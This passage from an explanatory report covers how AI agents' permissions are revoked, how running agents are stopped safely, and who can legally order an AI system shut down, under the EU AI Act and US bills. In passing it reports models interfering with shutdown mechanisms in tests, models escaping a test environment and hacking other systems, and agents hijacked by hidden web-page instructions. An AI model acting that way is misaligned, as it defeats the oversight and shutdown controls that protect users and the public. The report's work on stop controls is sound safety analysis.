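    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "user",
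      "reason_admin": { "en": "User withdrew consent" },
      "event_timestamp": 1796472300
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub_id` field limits the withdrawal to sessions that match both the traveller and the booking agent, so she can still log in herself. The sender can use the same `txn` value in every message about this withdrawal, which helps an investigator match records from several companies. The message must not contain an expiry field, partly so that no service mistakes it for an access token.

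The two profiles define the event types. According to Identiverse's *CAEP Deep Dive* (2023), the Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination profile (RISC) covers account security, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers sessions. If an attacker has taken over the traveller's account, the server would send RISC's "account disabled" message. If the traveller has changed their mind, CAEP's "session revoked" fits better. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight event types in all, including changes to a credential and to the level of risk.

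None of the eight event types is for revoking a single token. The working group considered a "token-revoked" event in April 2022, according to notes from the OpenID Foundation (2022). The framework has a standard way to identify a single token, but a sender that wants to revoke only that token has to agree on a message with each recipient.

### What recipients have to do

The framework lets each pair of companies decide whether a message is just information or an order. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter. A recipient must enforce a withdrawal "without undue delay" and stop using saved tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. It should also reduce access appropriately, for example by ending sessions, getting a new token with tighter limits or rechecking its policy. The audit log must include every such step and its cause.

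These rules apply only to services that have subscribed, and subscribing is optional. The draft also doesn't define "undue", so a company would have to set the calculation's ten-second target itself. A hotel that collects its messages once a minute can't meet that target. The interoperability profile isn't much help because it requires a product to support only one of three uses. For example, a product that reports whether laptops meet security rules can conform without handling revoked sessions.

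### Withdrawal along the chain

The hotel agent's chain is harder to deal with because each agent has exchanged its token for a new one. Suppose all the companies trust the travel company's authorisation server, and the services check tokens locally:

1. The traveller withdraws her consent. The server cancels her approval and revokes the booking agent's $600 token.
2. The hotel agent, which is comparing rooms for another search, tries to exchange its $250 token. The server refuses, provided it has kept a record that this token came from the cancelled approval.
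3. The reservation agent obtained its token for the hotel's server a minute ago. It sends a booking for a $240 room.
4. The hotel's server finds a valid signature, the right audience and a price within the limit. It confirms the room.

The last token remained valid because the Token Exchange standard treats each exchange as a one-time event, so revoking the original token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that came from it. The authorisation server can record which tokens came from which and revoke them all together, but this has no effect at a service that doesn't check whether a token has been revoked. The hotel would have to use introspection or subscribe to signals, and a small hotel in Lisbon will probably do neither.

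Token expiry doesn't necessarily end an agent's access quickly. If a server makes every new token valid for five minutes, and each token in a chain of four is exchanged for the next just before it expires, the last one can remain valid until almost 20 minutes after the first was issued. The server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces.

When the chain reaches another company's authorisation server, that server issues its own token with its own lifetime. The travel company's server can't revoke this token, so it can only send a signal and rely on the other company to act. Disabling the hotel agent's account would be a poor substitute, because the room-search company uses the same agent for other customers. Kushwaha's draft lists "parentDecommissioned" as a possible reason for a change of state, but does not require a service to disable an agent after disabling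 the agent that started it.

### Are short lifetimes enough?

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and there is a good case for them. The authorisation server doesn't have to keep track of who holds a copy of the token or which services might accept it. The small hotel needs a correct clock but no subscription to revocation signals. Short lifetimes also fail safely. If a signal is lost, a service that relies on signals alone may accept the token for another hour, whereas a five-minute token expires without any signal.

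However, someone still has to tell the issuer to stop issuing tokens. Agents renew their tokens automatically, so unless someone cancels the underlying approval or disables the agent, five-minute tokens in practice give it permanent access. Frequent renewal also makes every agent depend on the issuer. If the travel company's authorisation server is down for ten minutes, all thousand copies of the booking agent lose their access, including those halfway through a booking. An agent can also spend $600 before a five-minute token expires, since that takes only a call or two.

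It therefore seems best to use short token lifetimes as an upper limit and add a faster check where a single call can do serious damage. The hotel could check tokens locally for room searches and use introspection for bookings. Since an agent searches far more often than it books, this would prevent most of the harm while adding only a small share of the 7,200 extra requests. Signals are most useful between companies that work together closely, such as an employer and the services its staff use every day.

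### After the permission is gone

Even a revocation that reaches every service at once stops only future requests that depend on the revoked permission. The agents keep running until someone halts them using separate controls. If the hotel agent's program also has an API key from another source, that key still works.

The traveller also still owns a flight to Lisbon. Cancelling it requires separate permission, which the booking agent has just lost. If she withdraws all the agent's permissions at once, she has to find and cancel the bookings herself. It may be better to replace the agent's token with one that lets it look up and cancel existing bookings but not make new ones. If the agent has been hijacked, though, she should not trust it with that either. Whether she gets her $340 back depends on the fare.

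## Stopping an agent that is running

Cancelling the traveller's approval leaves the agents running, so someone also has to stop them. Engineers have long had to stop dangerous machines, and they have detailed standards for doing so.

### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), covers the emergency-stop buttons on factory equipment. A single human action must trigger the stop. The function must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. Until someone deliberately resets it, no start command can restart the stopped operations. The reset must not restart the machine.

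The machine also has to stop without creating new hazards, and cutting all the power can create them. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a tool cuts it, so the chuck may have to stay on after the tool stops.

A related standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop a machine. The table is based on summaries in *Stop Categories*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, and *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor. The last column adds the nearest equivalent for an AI agent.

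| Category | What happens to the machine | Allowed in an emergency? | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Yes | Ending the program at once |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Yes | Settling unfinished work, then ending the program |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | No | Pausing the program, which keeps its memory and permissions |

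### Copies, sub-agents and half-finished bookings

Much of ISO 13850 carries over to software. The rule that a stop remains in force until someone resets it is especially useful, because data-centre platforms often restart a program that has ended unexpectedly, and a scheduled job may start a new copy a minute later. So the travel company has to prevent new launches as well as end the running program.

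An agent running as many copies is harder to stop than a machine, where each stop button controls a section that the designers fixed in advance. If a travel company runs a thousand copies of a booking agent, copies start and end all the time, so a list of them may be out of date by the time a stop order goes out. It is safer to have the program around each model check for a stop order before every action.

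The room-search company runs the hotel agent, so if the travel company ends the booking agent, the hotel agent continues with the task it has already received. The A2A protocol lets one agent send another a request to cancel a task, but the other company's software has to carry it out. The request would then have to reach the reservation agent too.

Half-finished transactions conflict with another of ISO's rules, that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing the stop button. A worker can stop a metal press without hesitating if its designers have made sure that it stops safely. A traveller who stops an agent after it has bought a $340 plane ticket but before it has booked a hotel may end up with nowhere to sleep. She may hesitate if she has to work out what she is interrupting. The travel company can save her from having to do so by deciding in advance what happens to unfinished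 bookings.

An emergency stop must not replace other safeguards. This matters even more for agents than for machines, because an agent can spend the whole budget before anyone presses the stop button.

### Levels of stopping

Stopping "the agent" can mean anything from refusing one purchase to switching off a model that thousands of companies use.

| Level | What stops | What may continue | When it fits |
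|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One request, such as a purchase | The agent, which may try another route | The request breaks a rule |
| Session | The work on this trip | The same copy's work for other travellers | The traveller changes her mind |
| Agent | One running copy and all its sessions | Other copies; agents it has started elsewhere | One copy has read a malicious page |
| Fleet | Every copy of the booking agent | The hotel agent and other companies' agents | The fault is in the shared software |
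| Model service | The model's answers to all its users | Requests already sent; agents that can switch to another model | The fault is in the model |

The travel company can act at the first four levels, but only the model's provider can switch off the model service, which would affect many products at once. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

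The trade publication TechTarget recommends matching the response to the fault. If an agent is spending more than planned, slowing it down may be enough. A "session quarantine" suspends one piece of work without crashing the agent, while a "hard stop" closes the agent's connections, ends its running programs and revokes its keys. Early in an incident, the company often doesn't know whether one copy or all of them are faulty. A narrow stop may miss the cause, but stopping every copy interrupts all travellers who are halfway through a booking.

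A company can combine levels to avoid part of this dilemma. It could block purchases by all copies but let them keep searching while engineers investigate. Anthropic made a partial stop of this kind when it suspended internet access for its evaluations.

Companies use the term "kill switch" for very different controls, so a buyer has to ask what a particular switch stops. Okta's kill switch prevents an agent from getting new tokens but leaves it running, whereas TechTarget uses the term for revoking access, isolating an agent and halting it.

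### What counts as a safe state

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024), is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. The controller can be an authorised person or something else outside the system, such as another program. To be controllable, the system has to show the controller what state it is in and accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

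Several of the definitions help with the trip to Lisbon:

| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | No payment is under way, and the traveller knows what she owns and can still cancel it |
| Unsafe state | Any other state, including an uncertain one | An agent has sent a payment and nobody knows whether it went through |
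| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions | The hotel agent is still booking, but its connection to the control software has failed |
| Atomic operation | An operation that is guaranteed either to happen or not to happen | A single ticket purchase on a well-built system, but rarely a whole trip |

By these definitions, a program that has stopped is not necessarily in a safe state. If it stops while a payment is unresolved, the state is uncertain and therefore unsafe. A system can also fail at its task without entering an unsafe state. In an example from the specification, an AI system wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. Similarly, an agent that gives up without finding a hotel has failed, but this may do no harm if the flight is refundable.

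ISO/IEC tell designers to identify the states a system should be able to reach and to test whether it reaches them. They warn that developers cannot determine all possible outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so some states may never be identified. They count control as effective only if it works as intended, acts on the right parts of the system and has acceptable side effects, and they note that some side effects are irreversible.

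The specification covers automated AI systems in any kind of organisation, so it includes a booking agent. But it is mainly guidance, and its examples come from lending, model training and vehicles. The travel company still has to decide for itself what a safe state is when three other companies hold parts of the booking.

IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7009, sets out methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms, which bring a system to a harmless state when something goes wrong. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, approved work on the standard in 2017, years before language-model agents became common. The title is broad enough to include such agents, but the official summary does not mention them.

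StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an entry in a European catalogue of standards, describes procedures for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. Such ratings would help people compare agents, but the IEEE's own summary of the published standard doesn't mention the scale or certification. In November 2024 the IEEE authorised a follow-up project by the same working group.

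### Halting the half-booked trip

Suppose the traveller presses "stop" after the booking agent has bought the $340 flight and the reservation agent has sent the hotel a booking for a $240 room, but before the hotel has replied.

An immediate halt ends all the programs, if the other companies cooperate. The hotel may then send its confirmation to a program that no longer exists, and the traveller may have a room booked without knowing it. If she restarts the agent the next day, it will find no record of the first booking and may make a second one.

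A controlled halt might go like this, with a time limit that is only an illustration:

1. The travel company's control software blocks all new purchases and cuts the booking agent off from its model.
2. It asks the room-search company to halt the hotel agent and to pass the request on to the reservation company.
3. It waits up to 30 seconds for word of the room booking.
4. If it hears nothing, it looks up the booking at the hotel by its reference number.
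5. It cancels the room if this is free. Otherwise it asks the traveller what to do.
6. It tells her what she has bought, saves the records and ends the remaining programs.

| | Immediate halt | Controlled halt |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases | End at once | End at once, if step 1 works |
| The $240 room | Unknown | Confirmed, cancelled or reported as unresolved |
| The $340 flight | The traveller owns it and has to look up the terms herself | The traveller owns it and learns how to cancel it |
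| Main risk | Forgotten or duplicate bookings | The clean-up takes time and can itself go wrong |

The controlled halt is better here, but only if the model doesn't run the clean-up. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, letting the model clean up gives the attacker another 30 seconds. A simple program with fixed rules can do the clean-up instead. Like the magnetic chuck, it has to keep running after the rest has stopped. It also needs permission to look up and cancel bookings, so the company shouldn't revoke every token before the clean-up is done.

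TechTarget suggests that a company can roll back a transaction if stopping the agent interrupts it. This works well in the company's own database, but a travel company can't undo a booking in a hotel's system. It can only request a cancellation under the hotel's terms.

An immediate halt is better if the agent is doing more harm than an unfinished booking would, such as sending the traveller's passport details to a stranger. A company therefore needs both kinds of stop, just as a factory may use category 0 or category 1. A pause, the equivalent of category 2, is fine while the traveller thinks over a price, but it is a poor response to a hijacked agent because the agent keeps its permissions and a fault could restart it.

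### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the control into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. The article does not define a safe state or specify how fast the system must stop. It gives the stop control to the overseers, who need not be the people the system affects. If a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, for example, its staff must be able to stop the agent, but the article does not require the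 company to give applicants that ability.

This requirement, like registration in the EU database, probably would not apply to the booking agent. Whether it applies depends on what the agent is used for, not on whether it runs on a language model.

The duty also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the postponement that the Commission had proposed. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

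The same regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that will check high-risk systems. The listing shows that lawmakers expected the rules to cover some agents, but it adds no special requirement for stopping them.

### Guidance from OpenAI and Berkeley

Guidance written for agents covers more agents than the Act does, but it is voluntary. OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic systems described the ability to turn an agent off as a basic safety practice. In 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a more detailed profile that extends NIST's general framework for AI risks to agents.

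Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical post of March 2026, summarises the advice that organisations should set thresholds at which an agent shuts down automatically, keep a manual shutdown method as a last resort, and prevent the agent from bypassing either. People should also review the agent's work at checkpoints, for example after a certain number of calls or a certain time without supervision. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that the profile calls for emergency shutdown at its two highest levels of autonomy, 4 and 5.

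That threshold seems too high if it exempts less autonomous agents from having a stop control. An agent that consults the traveller about hotels can still get stuck and send the same request hundreds of times before it asks the next question. A simple way to end a session takes little effort to add, and it makes sense to offer one with every agent that can change anything outside its own program.

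The Stanford Law School post criticises the profile for treating shutdown as the end of one program. An agent may already have given tasks and keys to other agents, and stopping it does not stop them. This criticism is sound and applies directly to the hotel agent. The post recommends a layered system that also limits an agent's rate of activity and spending, saves its state when it stops, isolates it and reverses its changes. These measures come from a catalogue of 48 controls by the post's author, so the comparison with Berkeley's profile is not neutral.

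The program around the model carries out each action, so it can stop before every tool call. The post's further claim that agents don't work in discrete steps where one could insert a checkpoint is therefore less convincing. However, the post is right that a checkpoint after 50 calls comes too late if the third call bought a non-refundable ticket, so purchases need a check beforehand, regardless of the number of calls.

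### Stop controls in today's products

Staufer and colleagues looked for emergency stops in the public documentation of all 30 agents in their index, as one of 45 pieces of information they sought about each agent. They did not test the products, so an entry shows only that a developer has documented a stop control. It does not show whether the control works, how quickly it acts or whether it also stops sub-agents.

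In the index, 227 of 1,350 entries had no public information. The gaps were most common in the categories covering safety and evaluation and how agents interact with websites and other systems. Developers thus tend to be more open about autonomy and control, the category that includes emergency stops. But 135 of 240 safety-related entries had no public information, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. A customer may therefore learn that a product has an emergency stop but find no evidence of how the agent behaves when someone uses it.

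### Files that tell an agent when to stop

Some developers put stop rules in a text file for the agent to read. KILLSWITCH.md (2026) is a format for such files, which go in a project's main folder. The sample file sets a cost limit of $50, a daily limit of $200 and a limit of five failures in a row. It forbids actions such as deleting a database or sending bulk email, and has three levels of response: slow down, pause and notify someone, and stop completely after saving the state of the work.

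The format's website calls it an open standard, a label anyone can use without a standards body's approval. The site still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's shutdown requirements.

A file like this lets developers, auditors and managers read the same rules, and the project's history shows who changed them. Stating the limits in one place is also better than scattering them over prompts and settings.

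The weakness of these files is that an agent can read a rule and still break it. According to Agentik.md, which promotes this family of files, the rules are enforceable because the agent reads the file and "respects it by design". But if the file is only added to the model's context, it is no more reliable than any other limit in the model's instructions. A coding agent that can edit the project may even be able to edit the file.

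KILLSWITCH.md could support a proper control if other software enforced it, since its structure is simple enough for ordinary programs to read. The program around the model could load the $50 limit at startup, add up the costs and refuse further calls once the total reaches the limit, without the model having to know about the rule.

### A stop that does not need the agent's cooperation

In tests, some models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down. A stop control therefore must not depend on the agent's cooperation. TechTarget recommends keeping it outside the model's reasoning and prompts, and ISO/IEC's specification likewise separates the part that exercises control from the AI system it controls.

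An independent control is useful even if an agent usually obeys stop commands, because the model can miss a command while it waits for a slow website, or when hidden text has labelled the command as fake. TechTarget makes a stronger claim, that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. This is too strong, since many agents stop when someone tells them to.

An independent stop for the booking agent could consist of ordinary measures. The travel company runs the control software under an account that the agent cannot use. Before sending each of the agent's requests, a program checks with this software, and the company's platform can end that program from outside. The agent has no permission to change any of these parts or start copies of itself elsewhere.

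The network between the agent and the control software can also fail. If the agent keeps running when it loses contact, the control software can't stop it. TechTarget advises that an agent should switch to a locked or limited mode instead. The same method can help with sub-agents. The hotel agent could be required to renew its task with the travel company every minute and to stop when the renewals end. This would make bookings less reliable, because a short network fault would interrupt legitimate ones too.

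### No common command, deadline or test

No stop command works across agents from different makers. A2A's cancel request covers one task under one protocol, and a company that wants to halt a whole fleet has to use what its own platform offers. TechTarget reports no overarching design standard for AI kill switches.

There is no common response time for stopping an agent. The magazine TechTarget advises that a stop should take effect within fractions of a second, but its advice is not a standard. Even at that speed, an agent could complete one more purchase.

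There is also no common conformance test for language-model agents. ISO/IEC's specification describes how to verify and validate controllability in general, and the IEEE standard may offer a way to grade how safely a system fails. TechTarget recommends regular drills in which a company stops a live agent, measures the response time and checks that the agent has lost its credentials. The travel company could run such a drill in the middle of a test booking, with the hotel agent active. But its result would be hard to compare with a competitor's, because one company might stop timing when the model produces its last output, another when the last program ends, and a third only when every booking is confirmed or cancelled.

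## Who can order an AI system to be shut down

A traveller can press "stop" in a booking app, but she can't make the company that runs the language model switch it off. Whoever controls a system's programs and machines can stop it, but the authority to order a stop comes from ownership, a contract or a law. Someone with that authority may not be able to stop the system directly. A government agency, for example, usually has no access to a model's servers, so it has to order a company to act.

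### Five possible holders

| Holder | What it can stop | Where its authority comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her own task, if the app has a stop control | She gave the instruction | She cannot reach other companies' agents |
| Deploying company | Every copy of its agent | It runs the program | It does not control the model |
| Model developer | The model's answers to any customer, if it hosts the model | Its contracts and terms of service | It cannot reach copies that others run |
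| Cloud provider | The machines on which an agent or model runs | Its contracts | It may not know what the programs are doing |
| Government | Nothing directly | A law | It depends on a company to carry out the order |

Most of the authority to order an AI system shut down comes from contracts. TechTarget reports that some companies already include terms similar to a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors. But a developer that stops its model loses revenue, and the people an agent harms often have no contract with anyone involved. These problems are the main argument for also giving a government the authority to order a shutdown.

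The US government has already stopped AI models without a law written for that purpose. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (PYMNTS) dates the shutdown to 12 June 2026.

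### SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments

In 2024, California lawmakers tried to require that developers be able to shut down certain AI models. Their bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defined a "full shutdown" as ending the model's training and, where the developer controlled them, the operation of the model and its derivatives. Developers would have had to build in this ability before training began, describe when they would use it, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Cloud companies would have had to be able to cut off the computing power that a customer used for such a model.

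SB 1047 dealt mainly with the ability to shut a system down. The developer would normally have decided when to do so, although California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

In May 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These were promises about company decisions and did not require a shutdown mechanism, although news reports called them a kill switch. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own threshold.

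Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and applied strict rules even to the most basic functions of a large model. He did not single out the shutdown requirement.

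California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models, but these focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI models, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Unlike SB 1047, the resulting recommendations would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

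### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The sponsors cited the breach as an example of the danger, but the posted draft of their bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed it (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

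The bill covers only companies that pass both of its financial tests, although press accounts have disagreed on whether both are required. A covered company must operate an AI system developed using more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must also offer that system to others through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Income from other products does not count. The department would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

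The travel company would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold. But a booking site that earned $500 million from an agent built on someone else's model might be covered, even though it could not stop the model itself. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget thought lawmakers might refine this part, and expected very few companies to reach the threshold.

**What they must be able to do.** The department would have to issue rules requiring four abilities:

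- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' press release adds throttling (slowing a system down). The text, however, only requires the department to consider mandating it, as part of a graduated set of measures. These range from reducing a model's speed or computing power, through disabling one of its capabilities and suspending it, to shutting it down. They also include moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

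**What triggers an order.** The department could act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
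- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are high, but the last two triggers require no harm. On a literal reading, a booking agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page and reserves unwanted hotel rooms is pursuing an unintended goal. The department's response has to be proportionate, so it is unlikely to shut down a model for this, but the company might still have to report the incident.

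The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that a test is over once a model has escaped, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

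**How an order would work.** An emergency might proceed as follows:

1. The company discovers that its model has been hiding actions from a monitor. It has 15 days to report this.
2. The department consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. It orders a proportionate response, such as suspending some accounts or shutting down the model.
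4. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, notifies operators and users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
5. The department verifies this, for example through an inspection, and reports to Congress.
6. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and the department has five days to decide. If it does not answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

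A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The 15-day reporting period seems long for a law about emergencies, because the department could learn of an incident two weeks after the company did.

The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just reached the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be about 15 times its daily income. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily income, and the developer might find it cheaper to keep its system running while it fought the order in court.

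At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise it will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, and someone will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger by then because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. He also plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

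### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Congress also has three broader proposals for regulating the most powerful models, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are the easiest to compare with Lieu's bill. The table uses the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the Act's two original sponsors, has since revised the proposal, so the details may change.

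| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What the order can restrict | A system the company offers to others | Development, deployment or the company's own use |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; renewal needs a new finding |
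| First review | The department reconsiders its own order | A fast hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order |
| Maximum penalty for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurred, but only against the danger of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that only the Secretary of Commerce could issue it.

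Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Refusing a licence is less disruptive than a later shutdown, because no customers depend on the model yet. But a regulator may license a model that turns out to be dangerous in use, because testers cannot try everything that millions of users will.

The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act would also provide emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues criticise the draft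 because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, but the emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

A confidential draft bill from Anthropic was more protective of developers, because it would have required the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A court hearing beforehand is a better safeguard against abuse than one afterwards, but a model that is attacking other companies' systems can do a lot of damage before the court rules.

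### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act already gives national authorities powers of this kind, similar to those they have over unsafe toys or machines. If an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules, an authority can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also covers copies already in use and can mean disabling them. If the company does nothing, the authority itself can restrict or ban the system.

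The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the one behind the booking agent. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026.

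The EU's powers therefore apply more broadly than those in the US bills, because they don't require a covered incident or an imminent catastrophe. But they are designed for defective products. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is sensible for a model with a persistent flaw but too slow for one spreading through other companies' networks.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

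A shutdown order works only if someone can carry it out. Some developers publish their models' weights as files that anyone can download. A user with suitable hardware can then run the model without a connection to the developer. The developer can take down the official download page, but it can't delete the copies or find out who has them.

SB 1047 limited a full shutdown to models the developer controlled, so it did not require developers to stop copies they had no way to shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act is similarly limited to companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". A developer that only publishes weights is probably not covered. A large company that hosts the same model for paying customers could be, but shutting down its service would leave everyone else's copies running. The bill directs the department to consider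 how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, but this doesn't solve the problem of stopping those other copies.

Lieu replies that the danger is already coming from models whose developers keep the weights private. In an August interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. This is a good reason to start with models that companies can still switch off. That reason weakens as downloadable models gain the same abilities, and switching off a company's copy doesn't help if thieves steal the weights or the model copies them elsewhere. Only a decision before release can be fully effective for downloadable models, which favours the approach of the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

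### Services that depend on the model

An order to shut down a popular model would also stop the many products built on it. Suppose the booking agent has bought the $340 flight when its model is shut down. The travel company has done nothing wrong, but it now has thousands of travellers with half-booked trips. A hospital or a power company could be in a much worse position.

The sponsors' main reply is that the bill allows a graduated response, so the department could slow a model down, suspend some accounts or disable one capability before it shut anything down. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules. But the bill requires the company to notify customers only after it has received the order, so a travel company might first find out when its agents stopped working.

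Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* advises companies to document how each important system can be disabled, how long this takes and what else would stop working. A travel company could also arrange to switch to another developer's model, which would protect travellers if the first model were at fault. But if the fault were in the agent's own software, switching would keep a dangerous agent running, and the order against the first developer would achieve little.

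### Misuse and attacks

Under the bill, the department has to determine that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, respond proportionately and report to Congress, and a court can review its order. Some critics are still more worried about the government than about the models. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), a commentary republished by WCBM, warns in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim", which is an exaggeration given these limits.

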